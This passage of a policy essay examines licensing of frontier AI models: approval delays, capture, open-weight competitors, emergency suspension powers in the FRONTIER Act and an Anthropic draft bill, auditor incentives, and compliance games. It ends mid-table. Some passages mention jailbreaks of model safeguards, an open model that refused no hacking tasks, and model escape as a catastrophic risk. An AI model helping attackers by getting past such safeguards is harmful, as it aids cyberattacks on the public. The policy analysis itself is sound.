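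The study is strong evidence that approval costs keep small firms out, but it doesn't show that AI models could safely go without review. The FDA lowered a device's class only after seeing how it performed on the market, so the entrants were improving on something familiar. A frontier model with a new ability is more like a device nobody has used before. The study does suggest that a licensing office should move a class of models to lighter requirements once it has evidence about them, and that newcomers would gain the most from this.

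Rogers also looked at devices moved from Class II to Class I, where makers need no approval. Entry by new firms tripled, while entry by established firms did not change. Injuries fell, apparently because makers lost the protection from lawsuits that approval had given them. Safety improved most at large firms, since a small firm can go bankrupt instead of paying damages in full. A small AI developer could do the same after a disaster, so lawsuits would be a poor substitute for licensing if small developers were exempt.

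### Who loses more from waiting?

In Carpenter's 2004 model of drug approval, a delay to one product may cripple a start-up, while an established company can more easily survive the lost sales and its investors' doubts. The American review of AI models lasts up to 30 days. A start-up with enough money for a year would spend up to about 8% of that time waiting, which is unpleasant but rarely fatal. Castro reports in *Pre-Approval for AI Models Would Slow Innovation Without Improving Safety* that the Federal Aviation Administration takes five to nine years to review a new aircraft. AI developers replace their models within months, so a review that long would leave only companies that could fund years of work without selling anything.

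If only the leading developer has to wait for a review, it loses more than its followers do. The AI Security Institute's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) puts open-weight models four to seven months behind the leading closed models at offensive hacking. A 30-day review would take away a seventh to a quarter of that lead.

When every developer has to apply, competition depends partly on whether officials approve the first product of a kind faster than later ones. They have tended to do so for drugs, but the reverse is true for devices. In *Early Entrant Protection in Approval Regulation*, Carpenter, Moffitt and colleagues (2010) studied 1,080 drugs that companies submitted between 1950 and 2006 and the FDA later approved. The later a drug entered the market for its disease, the longer the FDA took to approve it, by about 3.6 months for each standard deviation in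 the logarithm of its order of entry. This is probably because patients press harder for a first treatment than for a second.

Ariel Stern of Harvard Business School found the reverse for high-risk devices. Smith School of Business' *Counting the costs and opportunities of medical tech regulation* reports that the first device of its kind spent about 34% longer in approval than the first one to follow it, and that the delay cost about 7% of the first device's expected lifetime revenue. This seems to discourage small firms from going first. According to Fierce Biotech's *Study*, private companies with revenues under $500 million made 14% of the follow-on devices but only 7% of the first devices of their kind.

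Licensing could either protect the largest AI developers or make it easier for others to follow them. Officials who had built tests for one company's model could reuse them on the next company's, as presumably happens with devices. But power companies and banks that already have one very capable model have little reason to press officials to approve a second. The hold-or-release rule doesn't settle the question, because a follower's model adds both less danger when attackers can already use the leader's and less benefit for users. If L and D both fall by three quarters, the threshold for holding the model doesn't change.

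### Being known to the regulator

Large drug companies get faster approvals than small ones. In *Why Do Bigger Firms Receive Faster Drug Approvals?*, Carpenter, Feinstein and colleagues (2004) studied 766 drugs submitted between 1979 and 2000 and found that early entry and the agency's familiarity with the applicant explained up to 70% of the large firms' advantage. Familiarity alone explained 30–55%. Many economists have assumed that political influence explains the advantage, but the researchers looked at data such as the companies' lobbying budgets and found no consistent sign that political clout sped up approval.

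Familiarity helps a company because an agency that has seen many of its applications already knows how carefully it works. In Carpenter's model, even a company with a somewhat below-average safety record has this advantage, because officials are sure what to expect from it. A newcomer that is just as careful, or more so, has to wait while officials learn about it.

The same advantage is probably forming in AI. CAISI has testing agreements with five companies, and Nolan reports that only a handful were present when officials explained the August framework. In September, 28 organisations sent President Trump a letter asking him to publish the framework, warning that one known only to the largest companies could influence market structure and enable regulatory capture (ARI, 2026). The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) led the letter with the Center for Democracy and Technology.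 The signatories included the Center for American Progress and Americans for Prosperity, which seldom agree about regulation.

Small companies seem to suffer from not knowing the rules. *Exploring Impediments Imposed by the Medical Device Regulation EU 2017/745*, a paper on Europe's rules for medical software, lists lack of knowledge as an obstacle to entering the market, especially for start-ups. Stern suggests that timely guidance from the regulator would reduce the uncertainty. Publishing the American framework would help too, though officials would still know OpenAI's testing staff better than a newcomer's.

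### The data behind a good classifier

A licence that limited false positives could itself create a barrier, because measuring them takes a lot of traffic. Suppose 1 request in 10,000 is a harmless question from a virologist, about 1% of these questions are wrongly blocked, and a developer wants to measure that rate to within a fifth of its value. It would need about 100 mistaken blocks, which takes 10,000 virologists' questions, or 100 million requests in all. A service with 10 million requests a day receives that many in ten days, while one with 10,000 a day would need 27 years.

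A small developer has ways around this. It can have a language model write practice questions, as Anthropic does, and a regulator could publish old test questions. Larger companies could also sell classifiers that read only text, but selling probes wouldn't work because a probe needs new training for each model.

If none of these is good enough, a small developer can catch enough attacks only by setting a threshold so cautious that it exceeds the limit on false positives. A regulator could reasonably relax that limit for services with few users, since their mistaken blocks affect few people. It would have less reason to relax the detection requirement, because one attacker can do great harm with a model that hardly anyone else uses.

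### Reporting a competitor's flaws

A company could also use the regulator against a competitor by reporting faults in its model. This would distort competition if officials acted on reports before checking them properly and companies lost nothing by exaggerating. The Cato Institute objects that the claims against Fable 5 came from another private company and reached the public only through the press. But that company, Amazon, had invested heavily in Anthropic, so the case is poor evidence that companies report flaws to hurt their rivals. It does show that a report can get a model taken off the market, as Fable 5 was for 18 days.

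Large developers have more staff to look for faults in rivals' models, but finding faults can be cheap. FAR.AI's testers broke the safeguards of two leading models for under $300 each, a sum a start-up could also afford. Officials could remove much of the temptation to use fault reports against rivals by testing every reported technique on competing models, including the reporting company's own. Anthropic ran its own comparison of this kind after the shutdown.

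### When approval brings in customers

Approval also has commercial value. In *The Market-Expanding Role of Regulatory Approval in Medicine*, Berger, Chandra and Garthwaite (2026) studied drugs that doctors could already prescribe for a disease although the FDA had approved them only for others. When the FDA approved a drug for the additional disease, its use for that disease rose by 25% within a year. The rise was larger where few patients had been taking the drug, and later approvals for the same disease brought smaller gains. The researchers attribute the rise to higher demand rather than to insurers lifting restrictions.

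A licence could therefore help a little-known developer more than a famous one, because buyers already trust the famous one. That would offset some of the fixed cost, but only for developers that can get a licence, and companies that publish their weights worry about being excluded. Some of them told Nolan they were unsure whether they could submit a model to the American review at all. Others argued that leaving open models out would push customers towards closed models with government approval.

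The drug study gives this fear some support, but the effect is likely to be smaller for AI. An approved drug has passed trials showing that it works, whereas the American review mainly assesses whether a model is dangerous. It publishes no results, so a bank learns from a completed review only that officials let the model go ahead. That clearance might matter a great deal to a defence contractor but hardly at all to a start-up looking for a cheap coding model.

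### Open-weight models outside the review

The opposite view is that excluding open-weight models from licensing favours their developers, who face no wait and no limits on their own staff's use of a new model. Castro expects pre-approval to burden American companies while foreign competitors carry on, and he doubts that it would stop determined attackers, who could download a foreign model instead. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* reports a score of 65.7% for the company's open-weight model, against 66.4% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 58.2% for GPT-6 Astra. A licence that covers only closed models would do little to protect their developers from such a competitor.

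However, open-weight developers may not stay unregulated. In October, China proposed export controls that would ban the export of AI technology for generating malware and restrict AI tools for finding vulnerabilities, as *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model As Fears Grow* (2026) reports. If the final rules treat publishing weights as an export, Beijing-based Moonshot might need the Chinese government's permission for a release that the US government does not review.

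### A safeguard that survives download

Moonshot voluntarily tried to make Kimi K3.1 Pro worse at hacking, because people who download the model could run it without a classifier. The company removed cyber-related material from the training data and the reinforcement learning tasks, but kept the material for general coding. In *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, Constantin (2026) reports the results of Moonshot's own test of how well the model exploits real software flaws.

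| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the previous model | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |

The cuts doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%. Even so, the released model solved more than twice as many tasks as its predecessor. If harm were proportional to this score, about 90% of the harm would still get past the safeguard. In the earlier example, no release was justified if more than 20% got through. A test score is only a rough measure of harm, but the safeguard is clearly weak.

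One probable reason is that hacking draws on the same skills as ordinary programming, which Moonshot wanted to keep. Another is that K3.1 Pro is K3 with a lot of further training, so it probably still had whatever hacking ability K3 had. Removing the material before a model's first round of training might work better.

The AI Security Institute's tests, published on December 8, support the same conclusion. K3.1 Pro performed about as well as Claude Mythos 5 on three new simulated networks. *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (Martin, 2026) reports that K3.1 Pro completed the attack on a small corporate network in three of ten attempts, compared with two of ten for Mythos 5, and that each success cost about $42. Ten attempts are too few to rank the two models, and no defenders were active on the networks. K3.1 Pro refused none of the tasks, so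 the testers didn't need a jailbreak.

Removing material from the training data produces no false positives in the sense used here, because the model blocks no requests. But it leaves defenders with a model that is slightly worse at their work, and no verification programme can give them the missing ability. An attacker with enough data and computing power may be able to restore that ability with further training.

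Moonshot's stated aim was only that its open weights not "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". They didn't, since OpenAI's Astra models can break into a network that K3.1 Pro could not. But this standard allows more dangerous open models every time the closed ones improve. Martin quotes an assessment by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre that abilities now found only in the best closed models will probably be available in open ones in 2027. A foreign power company that can't get Mythos can already use an open model instead, and so can anyone who wants to attack the company.

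Safeguards on closed models may slow this process a little. K3 was much weaker at hacking than the best American models. In a simulated 32-step attack, it reached step 17 on average, while they reached step 28.5, according to NIST. Michael Kratsios, the US science adviser, has accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable, which means training K3 on Fable's answers. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* points out that Fable's classifiers block advanced hacking requests, so the copied material would have contained few answers to them. If this explains K3's weakness, blocking those requests gave Anthropic some commercial protection as well as preventing misuse. The protection didn't last long, because K3.1 Pro has since caught up with Mythos 5.

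### Would this be capture?

Regulatory capture occurs when a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees, especially its largest firms. Lyons thinks Altman was sincere about the dangers when he asked the Senate for licensing in 2023, but adds that economists were less surprised than most people to hear an industry leader ask for it. By 2025, however, Altman wanted rules that would not slow OpenAI down, which is odd if he had expected a licence to protect the company. Perhaps he decided that the delays would hurt OpenAI more than the protection would help it.

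Supporters of licensing can reply that a threshold would exempt small firms, and that only a few companies can afford to reach the frontier anyway. The exemption answers much of the argument about fixed costs, because a start-up with a modest model would never have to apply. It is less help to a company about to cross the threshold. If that company spends $200 million on its first covered model, the $20 million application from the earlier example adds 10% to the cost, and officials don't know the company yet. Governments could pay for more of the testing, as they already do when CAISI or the British institute runs it. An exemption based on size can also let a small but capable model, such as o1-mini, through without review.

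Each frontier company matters more to competition because there are so few of them. If licensing discouraged one of five or six companies from competing, prices could rise and governments could become more dependent on the rest. Customers would barely notice such a loss in a market with hundreds of sellers.

Faster approvals for large developers would not prove capture, because the drug studies show that a neutral agency can produce the same pattern. Researchers would need to know when each company applied, when officials decided and how many models the company had submitted before. They could then check whether lobbying or political ties still made a difference. Carpenter and his colleagues could run that test on drugs because they could piece together review times for hundreds of applications. The American review of AI models is too secretive for outsiders to do the same, so neither a company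 that suspects favouritism nor officials who have treated everyone fairly can prove their case.

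## Who should have the power to block a release?

Officials should probably be able to suspend a dangerous model for a few days on their own authority, and a judge should then decide quickly whether the suspension continues. No detailed American proposal so far works this way. The leading bill in Congress would let the Commerce Secretary suspend a model for up to 45 days before a court could review the evidence, while a draft by Anthropic would require the government to convince a judge first. Other proposals range from requiring an agency to approve every frontier model to requiring no approval at all.

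| Design | Who decides | On what evidence | Deadline, and what happens when it passes | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government veto | A federal agency | Its own review, including classified information | No deadline proposed; the model stays unreleased without approval | None proposed |
| Emergency order | The Commerce Secretary | A finding of imminent catastrophic risk | The first order lapses after 45 days unless the Secretary makes it final | A department hearing, then federal court |
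| Court order | A federal judge | The Commerce Department's case | The model stays available until the judge rules | Presumably a higher court |
| Mandatory testing with a power to block | The government, after an outside test | Results in four areas of risk | Unspecified | Unspecified, but with protection against arbitrary decisions |
| Supervision of the company | Nobody blocks a single release | The company's practices as a whole | None | Depends on the regulator's powers |
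| Liability and voluntary testing | The developer | Whatever it chooses to test | None | Injured people can sue afterwards |

### An agency that says yes or no

In *Check Before Launch*, a memo for the centre-left think tank Third Way, Sexton (2026) argues that every frontier model should have to pass a review before public release. CAISI is one of the two reviewers he proposes. He says its authority would fit well with the Commerce Department's export controls, and it could use classified information more easily than a private body could. The drawbacks he sees are that government agencies are slow and that an office inside the executive branch is exposed to pressure from the White House.

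Sexton denies wanting to give the government a standing veto, saying "that is already the status quo". This is hard to dispute after the Fable 5 order. But if the veto were written into law, the agency could also block a release by not responding. He wants decisions to be time-bound and reversible, but doesn't say how long the agency would have or what would happen if it missed the deadline. If the developer could then release the model, the veto would do little more than delay it.

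### Private auditors and an emergency order

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), introduced in July by Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, would let the Commerce Secretary suspend a model. Private auditors, which the bill calls independent verification organisations, would examine the largest developers. A new Under Secretary for AI Security would license the auditors.

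The bill covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations. According to a *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office, the strictest duties apply to developers with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that favours the bill, notes that only these developers would need a licensed auditor. Developers in the tier below would need an outside check that they follow their own safety framework.

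A licensed auditor would report at least every six months on the developer's practices, including its internal use of models. It would have to judge whether the safeguards are good enough that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of both. This test is very close to the hold-or-release rule. An auditor could count false positives against a developer, because a biologist whose questions are wrongly blocked gets less benefit from the model.

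The Secretary's emergency power has a different standard, which doesn't mention benefits. It requires an "imminent catastrophic risk", which the bill defines as a present or impending risk that is foreseeable and material. The possible harm from a single incident must exceed 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. This wording doesn't require the harm to be likely, so a Secretary who saw a 3% chance of disaster could arguably act. That makes sense when the potential loss is huge, but it gives the Secretary a great deal of discretion.

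The procedure has several steps:

1. An auditor that finds an imminent catastrophic risk must tell the Secretary within 72 hours. The Secretary can also act without an auditor's warning.
2. The Secretary can issue a provisional order on a preliminary judgment, but must first give the developer a chance to respond and fix the problem, unless the danger is too urgent.
3. The developer has 10 days to request a hearing. The Secretary must decide within 30 days of the request and has to show adequate evidence for the order.
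4. The provisional order lapses after 45 days at most, unless the Secretary replaces it with a final order based on written findings. A final order lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it after making new findings.
5. The developer can challenge a final order in a federal court in Washington, which can overturn it if it is arbitrary or otherwise unlawful.

Except for constitutional claims, which a developer could bring earlier, its first appeal would go to the Secretary who issued the order or to an officer the Secretary picked. An 18-day shutdown like Fable 5's could begin and end before any judge looked at the evidence.

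Sexton objects that the bill never requires anyone to decide, before a launch, whether the public should get the model. He is right. Large developers would have to register by filing a disclosure statement and paying a fee before developing or deploying a frontier model, but they would not need approval. The bill is therefore better described as regular audits plus a power to recall models than as a licence.

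The FRONTIER Act grew out of a much longer discussion draft, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, which also had licensed auditors but listed no section on emergency orders. Two changes from the draft affect jailbreaks. The FRONTIER Act no longer counts any "failure of a model's risk-mitigation measures" as a critical safety incident, which could have included a very minor jailbreak. But it adds cyber weapons to the weapons for which a model's help can count as a catastrophic risk, so it would be easier to use against a model that helps human hackers.

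### Asking a judge first

Two days before the government restricted Fable 5, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* called for rules modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration's. A qualified third party would test each powerful model for risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. The government could then block or reverse a release, but only over those four risks and with protection against political favouritism. Quartz (2026) reported that the accompanying framework would cover models trained with more than 10^25 operations, if the developer had over $500 million in AI revenue or spent over $1 billion on AI research and development.

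The bill that Anthropic later circulated in Congress would give the government much less power. As Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, the Commerce Department would have to petition a federal court and prove a foreseeable and imminent risk. The harm would have to meet the same thresholds as in the FRONTIER Act and be caused by a bioweapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

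Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, adds that the judge would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the outside evaluators. The judge would also have to consider how much blocking the model would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode complained that the draft does not tell the judge to consider the harm from leaving the model available. The criticism of the drafting is fair, but a judge who had just found a risk of more than 50 deaths would be very unlikely to ignore that harm.

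The burden of proof is a more serious problem. In the earlier example, officials were right to hold a model with a 3% chance of being dangerous. If a judge took "imminent" to mean that disaster was more likely than not, the government would lose that case, and almost every other case about an unlikely catastrophe.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, quotes a reply in which Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, compares the proposal to how courts handle urgent workplace and chemical hazards. Cimino agrees that the bar can't be so high that the government never uses the power. Mowshowitz answers that mistakes with frontier AI may be irreversible, so the rule should be "take it down first and we argue about it later". He points out that the workplace safety law itself lets a court issue a temporary order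 without notifying the employer. Anthropic could adopt that feature and still leave the decision to a judge.

In his November essay, Amodei outlined five principles for a broader law: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, limits on how fast AI may improve itself, and pacing the frontier. Embedded evaluators are outsiders who work inside a company with access like an employee's. They could help whoever has the power to block a release, because they would already know the model and its safeguards when someone reported a fault. The last two principles concern development more than release, so they would require powers that a release licence doesn't provide.

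### Supervising the company, or only suing it

Under Ball and Ramakrishnan's approach, a regulator would examine how a company manages risk across all its models, without having to approve each one. A company with good practices could change a classifier overnight without new permission. But the regulator may have no suitable way to act against one dangerous model from a generally careful company. The FRONTIER Act addresses this by combining company audits with emergency orders.

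Lyons prefers to rely on developers' caution and on lawsuits. This avoids mistaken holds completely, but even a large company could go bankrupt before it had paid for a catastrophe. Suppose a developer worth $50 billion releases a model with a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion in damage. The expected damage is $10 billion, but the company can't lose more than it is worth, so its expected liability is only $500 million. It would save money by not buying a $2 billion safeguard that removed the risk, even though the safeguard would prevent five times its price in expected damage.

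Supporters of liability could answer that the law might require insurance, and that an insurer would inspect the developer before covering it. This would help with large but familiar losses. But an insurer would have as much trouble as a regulator estimating the chance of an unprecedented disaster, and would probably cap its payouts. Liability is therefore a useful addition to the other designs, most of which could keep it. Cimino says that Anthropic's draft preserves liability under state common law.

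### A minor jailbreak, three days after launch

Suppose a competitor's researchers report that they got a new model to find flaws in some code and write a simple exploit. Older models can do the same, but nobody has checked.

| Design | Likely response | Error it risks most |
|---|---|---|
| Government veto | The agency repeats the attack on this model and older ones, then probably leaves it on sale | Mistaken holds before launch, and reluctance to reopen its own approval afterwards |
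| Emergency order | The Secretary asks for a fix, but could suspend the model by claiming a catastrophic risk | A mistaken hold of up to 45 days |
| Court order | The department has too weak a case to file | Leaving the model on sale when the jailbreak is worse than it looks |
| Mandatory testing with a power to block | An outside tester assesses the jailbreak, and the government probably takes no action | Either error, depending on how quickly and well the tester works |
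| Supervision of the company | The regulator checks whether the company handled the report properly | Leaving a dangerous model on sale |
| Liability and voluntary testing | The developer decides whether to fix it | Leaving a dangerous model on sale |

Most of these designs would probably have kept Fable 5 available, unlike the process in June 2026. A requirement to try the technique on other models before acting might have been enough to prevent the shutdown.

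Under the FRONTIER Act, though, that comparison might not settle the matter. The bill excludes information that people can find in a similar form elsewhere, unless the source is another AI model of this type. A developer would have to rely on a different clause, which covers weapons assistance only when it "is not publicly available". It would then have to argue that help from a competitor's model is publicly available.

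If the jailbreak turned out to be severe, the designs that responded best to the minor one could do the most harm, because an attacker could use the model for days while lawyers prepared a petition. In the earlier example, a month without the model was a loss of 20 and a dangerous release was a loss of 1,000, so a week's suspension would be a loss of about 4.7. If attackers could do all the damage within that week, officials should suspend first whenever the chance of a severe jailbreak is above about 0.5%. If officials could check the report in a day, the loss from suspending would be only about 0.7, and a chance of 0.07% would justify it. Suspending first is a much better policy when someone can check the report quickly and has to lift the suspension if the jailbreak proves minor.

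The decision-maker could also leave the model on sale but demand a stricter classifier. The FRONTIER Act allows orders that depend on specified safeguards or apply only to certain uses. This would cause less disruption than a shutdown, but users would face more false positives and have no part in the Secretary's hearing. Anthropic's draft handles this better because it requires a judge to consider harm to users, which could include the blocking of harmless requests by the new classifier.

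### Politics and speech

An official who can block a model can also threaten to block it for political reasons. Hyperdimensional's *Leviathan Waking* observes that Anthropic did not formally need explicit approval to release Fable 5, but that common sense suggested it did. The company had disputes with the administration and supported Democratic candidates while Republicans held the White House. Whatever the motive for the June order, a company in that position might distrust any official with a veto.

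As protections, the FRONTIER Act would require the Secretary to notify Congress of an order within three days and to publish final orders, redacted where necessary. It would also make the emergency procedure the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk.

These protections have gaps. The Secretary must consult the Under Secretary but can ignore the advice. If the department has published testing methods, the Secretary must normally apply them before making a full finding, so a Secretary who wants more discretion has a reason not to publish any. Officials could also avoid the procedure by giving another reason for a restriction. Lutnick's June letter, for example, cited foreign military intelligence.

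Anthropic's draft may have the same gap. Stanciuc reports that the draft would bar any other agency or official from suspending a model, but Cimino says it would not replace export controls or other national security powers. If he is right, the draft might not have prevented the order against Anthropic.

A judge is harder for the White House to pressure, which is the best argument for Anthropic's approach. But Congress could let the Secretary suspend a model for a week without a court's approval and require approval for any longer suspension. Mowshowitz similarly wants a formal power to act first, which developers could quickly challenge in court.

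A government that decides which models people may use could also try to control what those models say. China's test already does this for political subjects. The American bills carry less of this risk because they concern deaths and property damage. CSIS notes that the EU's risk categories also include large-scale manipulation, which brings a regulator closer to judging the content of speech. Even under the narrower American definitions, an order to install a particular classifier could stop a model from answering lawful questions about biology. The user may then have a constitutional complaint, whereas a company's own decision to block such questions is mostly a commercial matter. A narrow order with a short time limit would be easier to defend in court than a general duty to avoid dangerous subjects.

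### Can a paid auditor be independent?

Fathom, an organisation that promotes independent verification, hopes the FRONTIER Act will create a competitive market of auditors. Competition could also make audits worse. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI warned that under Anthropic's draft, where evaluators certify themselves, auditors would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point". The draft forbids only payment that depends on the result, so an evaluator could follow that rule and still have an incentive to please the client in order to be hired again.

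Licensing auditors makes this less likely. Under the FRONTIER Act, an auditor could lose its licence if a model it had verified turned out to have inadequate safeguards, unless it had identified the problem and recommended a proper fix. The auditor would send each report to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer couldn't ask for a more favourable version before the government saw it. The Under Secretary could order extra assessments to check the findings.

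Still, only a handful of developers are likely to be large enough to need a licensed auditor, so losing one client could cost an auditor much of its income. The bill also protects auditors from lawsuits over catastrophes unless they are guilty of wilful misconduct. Supporters can argue that nobody would audit a frontier developer if one missed danger could bankrupt the auditor. That is plausible, but this protection makes the threat of losing the licence more important. If the department assigned the auditors and collected their fees from the developers, auditors would have less reason to please the companies they examine.

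### Secret evidence

Intelligence about who wants to misuse a model can change the estimate of its danger, even if the model hasn't changed. CAISI can get this intelligence more easily than auditors can, which is an advantage of Sexton's first option. Giving security clearances to a few of each auditor's staff would reduce that advantage.

Secret evidence also makes appeals harder. The FRONTIER Act would require the Secretary to show the developer, at the hearing, all the information behind a provisional order, with no exception for classified material. The Secretary would have to either reveal the intelligence to people cleared to see it or defend the order without it. This is inconvenient for the government, but a company can't fix a danger that officials refuse to describe. According to Anthropic's side, the company was in that situation for much of June 12. A judge could read the most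 sensitive material privately and give the company a summary.

### Who could do the work?

CAISI's budget is $15 million, which Sexton considers too small for systematic reviews. He wants at least $100 million a year, a figure he also found in the original Great American AI Act draft and in a proposal from the America First Policy Institute, a conservative think tank. If CAISI spent its whole budget on ten models a year, it would have $1.5 million for each and nothing left for developing better tests. With $100 million, it could spend $5 million on each model and have half left for other work.

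More money would not immediately produce reliable tests. In its review of OpenAI's blueprint for a federal framework, the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) found that severe-risk evaluations and third-party audits rely on methods that do not yet exist. This is a problem for every design, since a judge or a private auditor needs sound tests as much as an agency does. Sexton therefore wants a larger CAISI even if Congress chooses private auditors.

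The FRONTIER Act has its own capacity problem. The LessWrong post *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* criticises how little the bill does to set up the body that would run the system. The Under Secretary would have 180 days to write three sets of rules, including those for licensing auditors. The largest developers would then have up to a year after the first suitable auditor was licensed to hire one, so mandatory audits might start more than 18 months after the bill became law. The emergency power has no such delay, so the Secretary could suspend models during that period without the auditors who are meant to supply much of the evidence.

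### The bills after the election

Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that none of those bills had reached the House floor by mid-September. That month, the bill tracker LegiScan listed the FRONTIER Act as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee. Newsquawk (2026) relayed a Punchbowl report that Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar had been close to proposing a bill on advanced AI, but that disagreements with Anthropic had put it on hold. Any bill not enacted before the current Congress ends in January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it in the next Congress.

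The new Congress will also have to decide how much power to leave to the states. The FRONTIER Act would stop them from imposing new transparency, audit and incident-reporting duties on developers for catastrophic risks. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called the earlier draft the best federal framework yet proposed, but thought it would do more harm than good as written because it overrode so many state laws. According to Hashim, Anthropic's draft would also have prevented state legislatures and courts from suspending a model over catastrophic risks, and it would never have let the Commerce Department set standards for evaluators.

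Cimino replied that a national standard can justify overriding state laws if it is stronger than the states could achieve separately, and he promised to revise the wording. His condition is reasonable, but Anthropic's draft didn't meet it. If Congress removes the states' powers and creates a federal office that can't do its job, nobody will be able to block a dangerous model through a regular procedure, and officials will probably fall back on export controls again.

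## What would make a licensing regime stable?

A licensing regime is stable if developers, the government and the public would each rather keep it than leave or overturn it, and would still do so after a shock such as an accident, a wrongly blocked model or a change of administration. The present American arrangement is probably unstable, because it has no statute behind it and no published criteria, and it depends heavily on developers' wish to stay on good terms with officials. A regime can also be stable without being useful, since it can last for decades while approving nearly everything or almost nothing.

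### When does a developer comply?

A developer has a reason to comply when

K ≤ V + q × S,

where K is the cost of complying, V is the value of cleared status, q is the chance that officials detect a violation, and S is the penalty. K includes testing, delay and the business lost to false positives, but only the false positives that the developer would have avoided if left to itself.

| Cost (K) | Value (V) | Detection (q) | Penalty (S) | V + q × S | Complies? |
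|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10 | 0.5 | 50 | 35 | Yes |
| 30 | 10 | 0.3 | 50 | 25 | No |
| 20 | 10 | 0.3 | 50 | 25 | Yes |

In the last row, a better classifier cuts the cost of false positives by 10, which restores compliance without more inspectors. Officials could get the same result by raising detection to 0.4 or the penalty to about 67. The classifier helps only if false positives made up enough of the original cost and officials don't respond by demanding stricter thresholds.

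Nobody could launch an unlicensed chatbot in secret, so q is close to 1 for the most obvious violation. It is much lower for quiet ones, such as loosening a classifier after approval or using an unapproved model inside the company. Drug companies have fewer chances to hide violations. As Carpenter and Ezell point out, American companies must register a drug before they study it, and insurers usually pay only for recognised products, which helps to deter the sale of illegal ones. AI has no equivalent. But it has few frontier developers, and Carpenter and Ezell suspect this makes approval regulation more feasible, because a regulator can watch a handful of companies closely.

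The penalty also has to be one that officials would really impose. Shutting down a popular model harms its customers too, so a developer may not believe the threat.

K also depends on what competitors do. Suppose complying costs a developer 30 if its rivals also wait for approval, but 45 if they don't, because they take its customers while it waits. With the right-hand side at 35, each developer complies as long as the others do, and each leaves if the others leave. Both situations are self-sustaining, so one developer that got away with an unapproved launch could bring down a regime that had worked for years. Raising the penalty from 50 to 70 would remove this danger, since a developer would then do better to comply even if all its rivals had left.

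In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) models a similar pressure among three companies that choose how much computing power to put into research. Each gains from arriving first. A catastrophe would destroy what all three have at stake, but each company considers only its own potential loss when it adds to the danger. In the main example, the racing companies take 18 months to get from a model that automates machine learning engineering to one that surpasses human experts in every field, with a 75% chance of catastrophe on the way. A common limit on research would stretch this to 69 months and cut the chance to 4.1%. If only one company adopts the limit, its rivals slow down only partly, and the industry gets only part of the benefit.

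Gan took the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, so the absolute numbers deserve little weight. The comparison between policies is more useful. If every company spent 25% of its computing power on safety instead of 5%, but could still race, the chance of catastrophe would fall only to 53.6%. A licence that checks safeguards before release also doesn't limit the speed of research, so it might control misuse well but do little about the race. The model has no bearing on false positives because Gan leaves customers out of the companies' payoffs. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) cautions more generally that existing models largely assume winner-takes-all races, whereas shared safety benchmarks or joint testing could make companies more willing to cooperate.

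### Why would regulators keep enforcing?

The compliance condition takes q as given, but q depends on regulators, who may prefer to avoid the effort. Alalawi, Bova and colleagues study this in *Trust AI Regulation?* (2024) using evolutionary game theory, which assumes that people copy whatever has worked for others in their position instead of calculating the best strategy. In their model, users choose whether to adopt an AI system, developers choose whether to follow the safety rules, and regulators choose whether to enforce them.

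In the basic version, enforcement costs a regulator money and earns it nothing, so regulators stop enforcing. Developers then stop complying, however severe the official penalty is. Users still adopt the system if unsafe AI is better for them than no AI, and otherwise nobody uses it.

Rewarding regulators for each violator they catch is an obvious remedy, but it can produce a cycle. With one set of the researchers' numbers, and every user adopting, developers comply when more than a third of regulators enforce, while regulators enforce only when more than a third of developers cheat. Enforcement therefore reduces cheating until there are too few violators for regulators to keep enforcing, and then cheating rises again.

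In the third version, users know each regulator's reputation and adopt AI only if the regulator enforces the rules. Regulators get their funding from adoption, so one that stops enforcing loses its income even when every developer is complying. If the funding is worth 4 and enforcement costs 0.5, a regulator still gains 3.5 by enforcing at that point. If enforcement costs 5, it loses 1, and the regime collapses again. Informed users can therefore keep a regime stable, but only if enforcement costs less than the funding.

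This result applies only loosely to a real government. CAISI gets its budget whether or not people use AI, and a single agency can't copy its more successful peers the way a population of regulators can. The model is a better fit for private auditors, or for several governments watching each other. But it does suggest a problem with secrecy that is separate from fairness to developers. If officials don't publish what they test or find, users can't tell a careful review from a careless one, and officials lose one reason to be careful.

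*Both eyes open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) models private regulators that governments license, much like the auditors in the FRONTIER Act. In the model, a good regulator spends 1 unit more than a poor one and can detect unsafe companies, which a poor one cannot. Companies can see which kind they have before deciding how to behave.

| Payment scheme | Good regulator's profit | Poor regulator's profit |
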